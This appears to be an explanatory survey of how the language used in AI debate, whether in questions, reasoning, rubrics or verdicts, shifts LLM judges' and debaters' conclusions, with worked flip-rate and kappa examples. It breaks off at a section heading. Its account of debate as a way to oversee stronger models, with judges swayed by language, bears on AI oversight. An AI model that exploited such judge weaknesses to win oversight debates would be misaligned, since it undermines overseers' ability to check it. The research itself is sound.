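# Does the Language of Deliberation Change What AI Debate Concludes?

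## Where language enters an AI debate and how its effect is measured

In AI debate, AI models argue over a question, and then either a judge decides the answer or the models settle on one among themselves. The models are large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Most of them work in many languages, so the same debate can run in English, Korean or Arabic. Whether it would reach the same conclusion in each language has to be tested, and the result matters to anyone who relies on debates to check AI systems or to help groups of people agree.

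In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) describe a language model's judgements of a story about wealthy parents who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she first takes a paternity test. The model condemned the parents' ultimatum when it read the story in English, but supported them when it read a Chinese translation. This example involved a single model and no debate. A debate contains many such readings and judgements by several models, and the language can differ at each one.

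### Three uses of AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They asked how a person can supervise a system whose answers are too difficult for that person to check. In their game, two models receive a question and each states an answer. The models then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each model benefits from exposing the other's errors.

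Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge needs to know only whether the last disputed point holds, not everything about either place. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting.

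They also offer an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. They replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. On its own, H can settle only the problems in the class P. If one strong player supplies a solution for H to check, H can settle the problems in the class NP. If two players alternate for polynomially many steps and play perfectly, H can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The proof treats H as one fixed function of the transcript. If translating the transcript changes a judge's verdict, that judge amounts to a different H for each language, and the winning line of argument may differ too.

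This proposal also uses the judge's decisions as the training signal for the debaters. Once the debaters are trained, a user may receive an answer without a debate. A judge's sensitivity to language could therefore affect these answers too.

Many experiments now replace the human judge with an AI judge, a language model that grades answers or decides which side of an argument is right. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), weaker models judged debates between stronger ones. Debate worked better than having the judge answer directly when only the debaters could read the source article, but results on other tasks were mixed.

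Researchers also use debate to produce better answers, a purpose that *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes from oversight. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes a common form of the procedure, in which several models answer a question independently, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. After a fixed number of rounds, the majority answer becomes the final answer, without a judge. Accuracy fell after debate in many of the paper's groups of small and now dated models.

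Debate can also help people reach agreement. AI models gather or present a group's arguments and draft a statement, and the group's members make the final decision to accept or reject it.

### One debate, step by step

Suppose a Korean city official wants to know whether an inspection report written in English justifies closing a bridge. Two models debate the question, one arguing for closure and one against. As in the article-based tasks used by Kenton and colleagues, the debaters can read the whole document, but the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote.

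The input language is the language in which a model receives the question or material, and a single debate can have more than one. In this example, the official asks the question in Korean, but the evidence is a report in English. The Korean word for "justifies" may set a slightly higher or lower bar than the English one.

Before speaking, each debater writes out reasoning that the judge never sees. The language of this text, the reasoning language, can differ from the language of the question. Li and colleagues paired English stories with Chinese reasoning, and Chinese stories with English reasoning. They told the debaters which language to reason in, but they caution that such an instruction controls the text a model writes and does not directly control the computation behind it.

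The debaters then give their speeches in the language of deliberation. A debater who argues in Korean from an English report has to translate the evidence to quote it. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, debaters and judges had a tool that checked whether a quoted passage appeared in the article. If such a tool required an exact match, it would reject even a faithful translation, and the side relying on that quotation would lose its best evidence for a reason unrelated to the bridge.

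The judge then needs a rubric, the written criteria for a verdict. Irving and colleagues suggest one as short as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing", but even here a translator must choose how to render "useful". Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, isolated the effect of language at this step by holding emotional-support conversations fixed and changing only whether the criteria and instructions were in Korean or English.

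The language may also change after the Korean speeches, when the judge writes its reasoning in English and when the official receives the published verdict in Korean. If the judge found that "the report does not establish a need for closure" and the Korean text says that closure is unnecessary, the translation has changed the conclusion after the debate ended.

Language can therefore enter a debate at seven points: the question, the evidence, the private reasoning, the speeches, the rubric, the judge's reasoning and the published verdict. With six languages to choose from at each point, one debate has 6⁷, or 279,936, possible arrangements, so experimenters fix the language at most points and vary it at a few. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) varied three in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*. They had ten small open models answer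 questions and then assess whether their own answers were true. The language of the question, of the requested answer and of the assessment instruction each had six options, which made 216 combinations. Debates without a judge have fewer points, but each model's answer becomes part of the others' input, so every model receives text in the languages the others use.

### Flips, averages and kappa

A verdict flip occurs when a model gives different verdicts on the same item under two conditions, such as two languages. The flip rate is the share of items on which this happens. The net shift is the change in the average verdict, for example in the share of stories whose narrator the model finds at fault.

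Let *a* be the share of items that move from "not at fault" to "at fault" when the language changes, and *b* the share that move the other way. The flip rate is *a* + *b* and the net shift is *a* − *b*, so opposite flips cancel in the net shift but not in the flip rate. A net shift of ten percentage points therefore means that at least 10% of verdicts flipped, while a net shift of zero is compatible with any flip rate from 0% to 100%.

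Here are two invented models, each judging the same 100 stories in English and in Korean:

| English verdict → Korean verdict | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| At fault → at fault | 40 | 30 |
| At fault → not at fault | 10 | 20 |
| Not at fault → at fault | 10 | 0 |
| Not at fault → not at fault | 40 | 50 |
| **Flip rate** | 20% | 20% |
| **Net shift** | 0 points | −20 points |
| **Kappa** | 0.6 | 0.6 |

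Model A finds 50 narrators at fault in each language, so a comparison of averages would show no effect of language. Yet one user in five would have received the opposite answer in the other language. Model B's verdicts flip just as often, but always towards leniency. Real models can resemble Model A. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, up to 19% of Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts flipped, while its average shifts stayed below three percentage points.

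Kappa, the last row of the table, is a measure of agreement corrected for chance. Two sets of verdicts agree on some items even if both are random, and kappa removes that part:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the observed share of agreement and C is the share that chance would produce. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance. For Model A, agreement is 0.80. To find C in the common version named after the statistician Jacob Cohen, take how often each verdict occurs in each language and multiply: 0.5 × 0.5 for "at fault" plus 0.5 × 0.5 for "not at fault", or 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. For Model B the sum is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7, again 0.50, and kappa is again 0.6. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, recommend thinking of kappa in terms of disagreement: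 a value of 0.6 means that the two sets of verdicts disagree 0.4 times as often as chance would have them disagree. (The value of C depends on how lopsided the verdicts are, which complicates comparisons between judges.)

Cohen's kappa compares two sets of verdicts. For more than two, researchers use Fleiss' kappa, which *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) derives from pairs of raters. In a language experiment, each language version counts as a rater. If a judge accepts an answer in 20 languages and rejects it in three, the verdicts match in 193 of the 253 pairs of languages (190 pairs accept and three reject), so agreement on that item is 76%. A is the average agreement over all items, and C is calculated from the overall frequency of each verdict.

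None of these measures identifies the right verdict. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out that a judge can be consistent across languages and systematically wrong. When a question has a known answer, researchers can separate flips that introduce an error from flips that correct an error made in English, as Liu, Fan and Fu do in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026). A moral dilemma or a disputed border may have no known answer, and then a flip shows only that the model's verdict depends on the language.

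### What a fair comparison needs

Measuring the effect of language starts with parallel data, which presents the same items in several languages so that only the language differs. Liu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in 23 languages and asked the judge about the same correct option and the same wrong option in each. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a test of AI agents in eleven languages, applies the human verdict on the English material to every translation, on the reasoning that a faithful translation cannot change which verdict is correct. Any drop in agreement with the human verdict then comes from how the judge handles the translated text.

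This reasoning fails if the translation is unfaithful, because a model may then change its answer in response to altered content, which is not an effect of language. Even professional translations can have this problem. Yeom and colleagues audited a sample of professional translations of a widely used knowledge test and found major defects in 38 of 144 units. In 23 of these, the answer options no longer matched the originals. Two other question sets, largely machine-translated, had one major defect each in samples of the same size. Yeom and colleagues had checked those two sets earlier, which may explain part of the difference.

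A common check is back-translation, which means translating the text back into the original language and comparing the two versions. Han and Kim did this with two models from different companies, but a model also made the comparison, and no person reviewed the items before data collection. Li and colleagues had two bilingual speakers spot-check the stories, then repeated the experiment with a different translation system and found the same main pattern. This is stronger evidence because two unrelated systems are unlikely to introduce the same distortions.

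Experimenters also have to check whether a model answered in the requested language. In a sample of answers that Yeom and colleagues reviewed, only 61.4% did so. If some answers counted as Hindi are in English, comparing them with English answers would tend to understate any difference.

The remaining control is to run each version several times, because a model's answers can differ even when it receives the identical request again. If each version is run only once, this variation can be mistaken for an effect of language. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older, small OpenAI models choose the better of two good answers, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on their task. This figure includes some effect of answer order, which varied between trials, and the pairs were deliberately close in quality.

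These runs used a temperature of 1, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Output still varies somewhat at temperature 0, which should in principle make it repeatable. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on identical material at temperature 0 and found flip rates from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge and the test. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flipped on about 5% of items in two tests of paired answers, but the overall winner of each comparison never changed. Random flips mostly cancel in an average, so noise inflates a flip rate far more than it affects a net shift. Somewhat newer judges also vary. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a single run matched the model's own majority verdict about 96.5% of the time for GPT-5.4 and about 98% for Claude Opus 4.6.

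The published flip rates are calculated differently, so they can't be compared directly. If a judge decides nine runs for one side and one for the other, Yagubyan's measure gives 10%, the share of runs outside the majority. Ayyagari's gives 20%, because nine of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree. A language comparison compares one run in English with one in Korean, so Ayyagari's pairwise rate is the right baseline.

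That baseline makes it possible to isolate the effect of language. Suppose a model finds a certain narrator at fault with probability *p* in English and *q* in Korean. Two English runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), two Korean runs with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and an English and a Korean run with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the two same-language rates from the cross-language rate leaves (*p* − *q*)², which is zero exactly when language makes no difference. If *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.6, English and Korean verdicts differ in 42% of comparisons. Verdicts within one language differ in 33% on average, so language accounts for the other nine percentage points.

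Few language experiments repeat identical requests to measure how often answers flip by chance. Han and Kim did this for part of their material, which gives a baseline for their language flips. Li and colleagues ran each condition once at temperature 0, so their flip rates contain an unknown amount of noise. Judging by Ayyagari's figures, the noise may be a few percentage points, although those figures come from other models and another task.

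### Whole debates and their parts

Most of the evidence on language covers only part of a debate. Li and colleagues tested how one model reads a story and reasons about it, which corresponds to a debater's private preparation or to a judge working alone. Han and Kim tested the rubric, Liu and colleagues tested the judge's assessment of a finished answer, and Yeom and colleagues tested a model's assessment of its own answer. None of these experiments had one model reply to another.

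In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) ran whole debates on 71 motions in six languages, with the same models in the same roles for every version of a motion. Lai measured how far later arguments returned to earlier ones and how another model rated the quality of the debate. Nobody declared a winner, so the experiment tests whether language changes the course of a debate, but not whether it changes the verdict.

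Predicting how language affects a whole debate from its effects on the parts requires an assumption about how debating changes models' initial positions. Experiments that did not compare languages suggest that this varies. In Qian's debates on 50 opinion questions, the participants' final choice matched their initial one in over 90% of comparisons. If that were typical, a difference between languages in the opening positions would mostly remain at the end. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) covers 1,000 moral dilemmas. In one pairing, Gemini 2.0 Flash abandoned its first verdict in 41.2% of debates, while its opponent changed its own in 0.6%. In that pairing, an effect of language on the opponent's opening verdict would largely decide the outcome, while the same effect on Gemini's might disappear.

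Measuring language's effect on the judge is similarly difficult. A test with fixed answers measures how the judge responds to a translation of the same text, but debaters working in another language may write different speeches, so the judge would be ruling on different material. Measuring the combined effect requires running complete debates to a verdict in each language and repeating them within each language, because each speech responds to the ones before it and a small random difference in the opening can lead to a different argument by the close.

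## One moral dilemma, read in one language and reasoned about in another

The model condemned the wealthy parents' paternity-test ultimatum when it read the story and reasoned in English, and supported it when it did both in Chinese. To separate the effect of the reading language from that of the reasoning language, Li and colleagues used mixed conditions, with the story in one language and the reasoning in the other. In this dilemma, the verdict followed the reasoning language. The model supported the parents when it read the story in English and reasoned in Chinese, and condemned them when the languages were swapped.

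The distinction matters when setting up a debate. If reading causes the difference, translating the evidence can change the outcome. If reasoning causes it, two judges could read the same original document and still disagree because they reasoned in different languages. Earlier experiments, such as those in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2024), changed only the language of the prompt, so their results cannot separate the two causes. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) has the same limit. It found significant differences between English and Russian judgements, even though the models' moral reasoning scored highly in both languages.

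### The two-by-two experiment

Li and colleagues used two sets of dilemmas. They collected 847 from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and other users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Most of these are about families and households. They adapted another 1,048 from a Chinese test of moral judgement, rewriting multiple-choice questions as first-person stories, many about workplaces and civic rules. Language models then translated each set into the other language.

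Thirteen models judged the stories, and nine completed all four combinations of story language and reasoning language: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Ernie 4.5, GLM-4.6, Grok 4, Magistral Medium, Nemotron Nano and GPT-OSS. Of the other four, two did not reason in Chinese when told to, and two produced no separate reasoning text. All nine are 2025 models, and some are small.

Let *Y*(*s*, *r*) be the percentage of narrators that a model finds at fault when the story is in language *s* and the reasoning in language *r*, with E for English and C for Chinese. The two effects are:

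Input effect = ½ × ( |*Y*(C, E) − *Y*(E, E)| + |*Y*(C, C) − *Y*(E, C)| )

Reasoning effect = ½ × ( |*Y*(E, C) − *Y*(E, E)| + |*Y*(C, C) − *Y*(C, E)| )

Each formula changes one language while holding the other fixed, does this twice, and averages the two shifts. The vertical bars remove the sign, so the result gives the size of a shift but not its direction. Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, had these at-fault rates on the Reddit stories:

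| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **English story** | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| **Chinese story** | 57.4% | 30.9% |

Changing the input language (moving down a column) shifts the rate by 2.5 or 2.8 points, so the input effect has an average size of about 2.7 points. Changing the reasoning language (moving across a row) shifts it by 21.2 or 26.5 points, an average of about 24.

Ernie is the extreme case. Across the nine models, Li and colleagues report an average reasoning effect of 7.2 points and an average input effect of 3.5 on the Reddit stories, and 6.9 and 3.3 on the Chinese ones. Putting the at-fault rates from the paper's appendix into the formulas gives different averages, 11.3 and 7.2 points for the Reddit stories and 6.2 and 2.0 for the Chinese ones. Grok's figures also conflict with each other. Its at-fault rate on the English Reddit stories rises by 19 points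 when only the reasoning language changes, but its flip rate for that change is 12%, and a net shift cannot exceed the flip rate if both cover the same stories. Reasoning language has the larger average effect in both sets of averages, but the two-to-one ratio is less certain than the paper suggests.

A rerun of the Reddit experiment provides better evidence, because its figures for individual models do produce the published averages. Li and colleagues retranslated the stories with Google Translate and tested eight of the models. The reasoning effect averaged 7.8 points and the input effect 3.4. Almost all of the gap came from Ernie, DeepSeek and Nemotron. For the other five models, including Claude and Grok, each effect averaged 3.3 points, so reasoning language mattered no more than input language on average.

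### Direction and scatter

Flip rates give a different picture from these averages. Between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions, each model's highest flip rate across the two sets ranged from 16% for GLM to 37% for Ernie. When only one language changed, the choice of which one made little difference to the number of flips on the Reddit stories. On the Chinese stories, changing the language of the story flipped more verdicts than changing the language of the reasoning. The averages for the nine models are:

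| | Reddit: shift in average | Reddit: flip rate | Chinese set: shift in average | Chinese set: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Story language changes** | 3.5 points | 18% | 3.3 points | 16% |
| **Reasoning language changes** | 7.2 points | 18% | 6.9 points | 13% |

This happens because flips caused by the story's language mostly cancel out, while flips caused by the reasoning language tend to go the same way. For example, changing the story's language flipped 28.0% of Ernie's Reddit verdicts, and changing the reasoning language flipped 32.1%. If both comparisons start from the all-English condition, the at-fault rates above imply that a Chinese story moved about 15% of verdicts towards "at fault" and 13% away from it, while Chinese reasoning moved about 5% towards it and 27% away.

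The pooled results lean the same way, but less strongly. Li and colleagues compared 13,017 pairs of verdicts that eight models gave on Reddit stories. The verdicts in each pair came from the same model and story language but different reasoning languages. They disagreed in 2,518 pairs. In 1,710 of these, the verdict was "at fault" with English reasoning and "not at fault" with Chinese reasoning, while the other 808 showed the reverse. The difference between these two counts is 6.9% of all pairs.

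If reasoning in Chinese shifts AI judges' verdicts in one direction, a panel of several judges who all reason in Chinese would not remove the shift. Once the shift is known, though, it can be corrected, for instance by requiring slightly stronger grounds for a finding. If the language instead scatters verdicts in both directions, no adjustment to the standard for a finding would repair them.

Many of the same stories seem to be vulnerable to both changes. Switching both languages flipped about 21% of Reddit verdicts on average, only slightly more than switching one. Li and colleagues estimate that in about half of the unstable cases, either change alone would be enough to flip the verdict. They calculated this from overall rates and did not follow each story through the four conditions, but the pattern would make sense if most flips occur in close cases, where a small influence either way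 decides the verdict.

### More lenient, with similar priorities

Most models were more lenient in the all-Chinese condition than in the all-English one. Nine of the 13 found fewer narrators at fault on the Reddit stories, and 12 did so on the Chinese stories. The models were already lenient by human standards. On average they blamed 39.6% of the Reddit narrators, while the forum's users had blamed 53.6%, although those users are a self-selected group.

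Li and colleagues then examined whether the models had changed their moral priorities or only their severity. They used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few kinds: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Five language models rated how far each narrator's outlook upheld or violated each concern, on a scale from −2 to +2. The researchers divided authority into family authority and institutional authority, and fitted this equation for each model and condition:

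log( *P* / (1 − *P*) ) = β₀ + Σ β*ᵢ* × score*ᵢ*

*P* is the probability of finding the narrator at fault. Each β*ᵢ* measures how strongly the verdict depends on one concern, and β₀ measures how severe the model is before it takes any of them into account. On the Reddit stories, Ernie's β₀ was about +0.2 when it was told to reason in English and between −0.7 and −0.9 when it was told to reason in Chinese, whichever language the story was in. The order of the other coefficients changed much less. Across models, the rank correlation between the English and Chinese orderings averaged 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. Li and colleagues conclude that the models apply the same priorities more leniently, which should be easier to correct than a change of values.

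This evidence averages over hundreds of stories and compares the order of only seven coefficients. In individual cases the reasons could differ sharply. One Reddit narrator had asked her sister and brother-in-law, who were staying with her after losing their home to medical debts, to stop showering together. The all-English verdict was that she was at fault for imposing a needless restriction on guests under extreme stress. The all-Chinese verdict was that she was not at fault, because homeowners may set basic rules and shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture. Li and colleagues selected such cases because the change was large, and the story's language changed along with the reasoning language, so the examples cannot show that reasoning language was responsible. They do show that a model can keep its general priorities and still apply a different norm to a particular dispute,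 whether or not local people hold that norm. In a debate, the opposing side would then have a different argument to answer.

### Other explanations for the shift

The instruction that set the reasoning language told the model that it was "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", or the English equivalent, so some of the shift may come from playing a character. Li and colleagues tested this with three models and 30 stories by telling the models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would use in English. The flip rate relative to English answers fell from 50.0% under the native-speaker instruction to 36.7% for Ernie, from 28.6% to 25.0% for Qwen, and from 11.5% to 7.7% for Claude. The test is too small to settle much, since a difference of one story would be enough to produce the change for Qwen or for Claude.

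When told to, models nearly always reasoned in Chinese about English stories, but some did not reason in English about Chinese stories. Ernie followed the instruction to reason in English for 37% of the translated Reddit stories and for none of the stories in the Chinese set. On the Chinese set, it still found 43.6% of narrators at fault under the English instruction and 31.5% under the Chinese one. Its reasoning was in Chinese both times, so something else must explain the difference, such as the assigned character or the language of the final explanation. Averaged over both sets, the six models that followed the instruction more than 90% of the time had a reasoning effect of 5.2 points and an input effect of 3.5. The three that followed it less often had a reasoning effect of 10.7 points. Non-compliance therefore does not explain the whole reasoning effect, but the six compliant models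 provide a more cautious estimate of it.

The Chinese reasoning also had only about a quarter as many characters as the English. Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing, so the count exaggerates the difference in content. Still, lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter reasoning, and some of the leniency could come from considering cases less fully. Li and colleagues have not tested this by comparing only reasoning of similar length.

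Verdicts flipped in 14.5% of the pairs whose English and Chinese reasoning was most similar (the top quarter), compared with 19.3% of all pairs. The rate dropped to 2.9% when the final explanations were very similar too, but that figure is less informative. The model writes its explanation after its verdict, to justify it, so opposite verdicts will rarely come with similar explanations. The 14.5% rate suggests that reading a model's reasoning will often not reveal that language affected the verdict, although automated similarity scores can miss a small difference that decides a case.

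The translations raise doubts especially about the input effect. Li and colleagues had asked for natural, colloquial text, culturally adapted where appropriate. YouTube clips became videos on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, and a sister-in-law whose age the original excerpt did not mention became a woman of about sixty who still lived with her mother. A reader might well judge her more harshly for that. The rerun used Google Translate, which is more literal, and the overall shift towards leniency from all-English to all-Chinese conditions was 2.6 points, compared with 5.6 originally, though the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant. No condition used a reworded English story, so part of the scatter could be a response to new wording in general rather than to Chinese.

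Random variation is a smaller threat to the directional result. With only single runs, an unknown amount of both flip rates is noise. But noise could hardly explain the net shifts, because random flips on 5% of 847 stories would usually move the average by less than one point.

Testing only one pair of languages is a more serious limitation. The leniency might be specific to Chinese, or it might appear in any language other than English. Li and colleagues mention a third possibility, that a mismatch between the two languages causes some of the shift. Testing more languages in the same design would separate these explanations.

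### People judging in a foreign language

Li and colleagues compare their findings with the foreign-language effect in psychology, in which people judge some moral dilemmas differently when reading them in a language they learned later in life. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known experiments, which used the footbridge dilemma. It asks whether to push a heavy man off a bridge, killing him, to stop a train that would kill five people. Among 317 participants in four countries, 20% of those reading in their native language would push him, compared with 33% in a foreign language. In a second experiment with 725 people, the figures were 18% and 44%.

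The second experiment also tested two other explanations. The first was that people who struggle with a foreign language answer at random, which would move both low and high figures towards 50%. But in the switch dilemma, where the choice is to divert the train onto a track with one person on it, 81% accepted the sacrifice in their native language and 80% in a foreign one. The second was that a particular language brings its own culture's norms to mind. But the effect depended on whether the language was foreign, not on which language it was: native English speakers were more willing to push the man in Spanish than in English (40% to 18%), and native Spanish speakers were more willing in English than in Spanish (47% to 19%).

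Costa and colleagues attribute the effect to weaker emotional reactions in a foreign language. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, tested that explanation with Chinese students. When they read the dilemma in Chinese, 9.7% found pushing the man permissible, compared with 22.2% in English. The students reported less distress in English for both the footbridge and switch dilemmas, but their judgements changed only for the footbridge. Their distress did not account for that change. Geipel and colleagues propose instead that a foreign language makes social and moral norms harder to bring to mind.

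A third account holds that people think more carefully in a foreign language because using it takes more effort. Some experiments that measure concern for rules and concern for consequences separately provide evidence against this. *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* (Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf, 2021) reviews several in which a foreign language weakened both concerns. So someone who accepts the sacrifice more readily in a foreign language may not be weighing lives more carefully.

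The effect is small. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 97 results from 9,672 participants and found an average difference of 0.23 standard deviations. The difference was 0.32 for personal dilemmas such as the footbridge. For everyday moral judgements, the category closest to the Reddit stories, it was 0.12 and not statistically reliable.

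Findings on who shows the effect are inconsistent. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024), a review of 57 experiments, found it regularly in personal dilemmas among people with intermediate skill in the foreign language, but only irregularly among highly skilled speakers. *Meanness trumps language* (Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues, 2023) found no effect in 52 students who had spoken Catalan and Spanish from an early age. *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis, found that the effect varied with the similarity of the two languages but not with proficiency.

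Some careful replications have found no effect. Nadarevic and colleagues preregistered two experiments with German speakers reading in German or English, and neither produced the effect, although the first had only 64 participants. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) also reports two preregistered studies, with no overall change in what people decided. In the first, native English speakers who read the dilemmas in Spanish did take longer, feel less sure and reverse their initial answer more often.

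The comparison with language models is loose, partly because accepting that one person should die to save five is different from excusing someone who behaved badly in a family quarrel. The human finding closest to leniency, which Hu and colleagues cite from earlier work, is that people rated wrongs such as consensual incest as less severe in a foreign language.

It is also unclear which language would be foreign to a model. Five of the 13 models came from Chinese companies, and four of these became more lenient in Chinese on both sets of stories. If Chinese were their native language, the human pattern would predict more leniency in English. But they may have learned from more English text than Chinese, which would reverse the prediction. Costa and colleagues solved this problem by testing native speakers of each language in both languages. An equivalent AI study would compare models trained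 mainly on Chinese with models trained mainly on English.

Finally, Costa and colleagues changed the language of the whole experiment, including the consent form and the conversation with the experimenter, so their comparison corresponds to the one between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions. A human parallel to the mixed conditions would have bilingual people read a dilemma in one language and write out their reasons in the other.

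## Moral verdicts in six languages, compared with native speakers' answers

A model that gives a different verdict in Hindi than in English may be adapting to Hindi speakers' views or making mistakes in Hindi. Li and colleagues separated the effect of reading in Chinese from the effect of reasoning in Chinese, but either effect could still be adaptation or error.

Sometimes a model's explanation shows whether a verdict that changes with the language reflects a different moral norm or an error. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer was taking a break after overworking. A model accepted this as a reasonable explanation in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, and gave no readable verdict in Hindi. In Arabic it called the decision unreasonable because the trainer could no longer train effectively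 and there was no point in continuing with her. That is a reason for stopping, so the verdict contradicts the explanation, and no Arabic moral norm is needed to account for it. Most changes of verdict are harder to interpret, and the only way to tell whether they are errors is to ask speakers of the language about the same dilemma.

### Labels from speakers of each language

Many experiments don't collect answers from native speakers of each language. They translate the questions from an English dataset, keep the labels (the answers that count as correct) from English-speaking annotators, and count every departure from those labels as an error. *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used this method and found that GPT-4, now an old model, matched the labels on 96.5% of short moral scenarios in English and 86.7% in Vietnamese. If Vietnamese speakers disagree with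 some of the labels, a model that answered as they do would be marked wrong.

For *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, Kumar and Jurgens (2025) recruited paid participants through Prolific to judge dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Three people in each language chose between two possible actions in each dilemma. Farid and colleagues used 194 of these dilemmas and treated the majority choice in each language as the correct answer for that language. A model answering in Hindi therefore gains points for agreeing with the majority of Hindi speakers, whatever English speakers chose.

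Only the labels are native to each language, though Farid and colleagues describe the dilemmas as native too. Kumar and Jurgens had a language model write 144 of the 194 dilemmas in English, based on classic dilemmas from psychology, and took the other 50 from Reddit. They then translated everything by machine and checked the results by hand. In one dilemma, a police officer called Kevin must either arrest his cousin on weak evidence or hold off and investigate further. In the Chinese version printed in their paper, the second option omits the words about holding off and investigating. It begins with the risk that the real culprit will claim more victims, and translates "claim" with a verb that means "assert". If annotators and models read the same garbled option, neither has an advantage, but both may guess, which would lower their agreement for reasons unrelated to morality.

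Three annotators are also a small sample of a language community. Suppose that 70% of Hindi speakers would choose the first action in some dilemma. A majority of a three-person panel would choose that action only 78% of the time, so even a model that always picked the more popular action would appear wrong in 22% of such cases. The best achievable score falls as a community divides more evenly, and this limit may differ between languages.

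### What lies behind the Hindi score

Farid and colleagues tested 13 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The current version of their paper includes models from 2026. They wrote the instructions in the language of each dilemma and told the models to reason step by step before deciding. The score is weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model picks each option more often where it is correct and less often where it is wrong. When the two options are correct equally often, random guessing scores about 0.5, and always choosing the same option scores 0.33.

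| Score against native labels | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average of 13 models** | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| **Qwen3.5 27B** | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| **Gemma 4 26B** | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

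The average scores fall sharply across the row, whereas they would be similar if the models were adapting well to each community. Farid and colleagues conclude that the models do not adjust to community norms. The Hindi average, however, combines two very different groups of models. The two Llama models in the table score 0.79 and 0.70, about the same as in English, while the other 11 all score 0.35 or less, which is worse than guessing.

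Scores that low are hard to explain as moral disagreement. To score 0.13 by its choices alone, a model would have to pick the action that Hindi speakers rejected in nearly nine out of ten dilemmas. Gemma 4 26B also generally understands Hindi, since it scored 0.93 on questions of everyday morality translated into the language. The models more likely fail at this task in particular, for example by giving answers without a readable verdict (as in the trainer example) or by always naming the same option. The 0.32 figure is therefore good evidence that many of these models are unreliable on this task in Hindi, but weak evidence about the moral views they express in Hindi.

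The Russian result looks more like a real failure to adapt. Farid and colleagues also compared the models' verdicts across languages. On these dilemmas, the verdicts in any two of English, Spanish and Russian differed in only 9% to 13% of cases. If the answers were all scored against a single set of labels, changing 13% of them could lower accuracy by at most 13 points, but the Russian score is 18 points below the English one. This comparison is rough, because F1 is not the same as accuracy and unreadable answers may affect the two figures differently. But it suggests that Russian speakers sometimes chose differently from English speakers, while the models gave much the same answers in both languages.

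English also came first on the datasets with English labels, as one would expect. On a dataset that Chinese authors wrote and Chinese annotators labelled, however, Farid and colleagues report that Russian did best, with 0.51, and that Chinese had no advantage. But averaging the 13 model scores in the paper's appendix puts English first, with 0.52, followed by Russian with 0.51 and Chinese with 0.46. All three are close to what guessing would achieve on a two-way question, so their order is little evidence of whose morality the models follow.

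### The models' reasons and the communities' values

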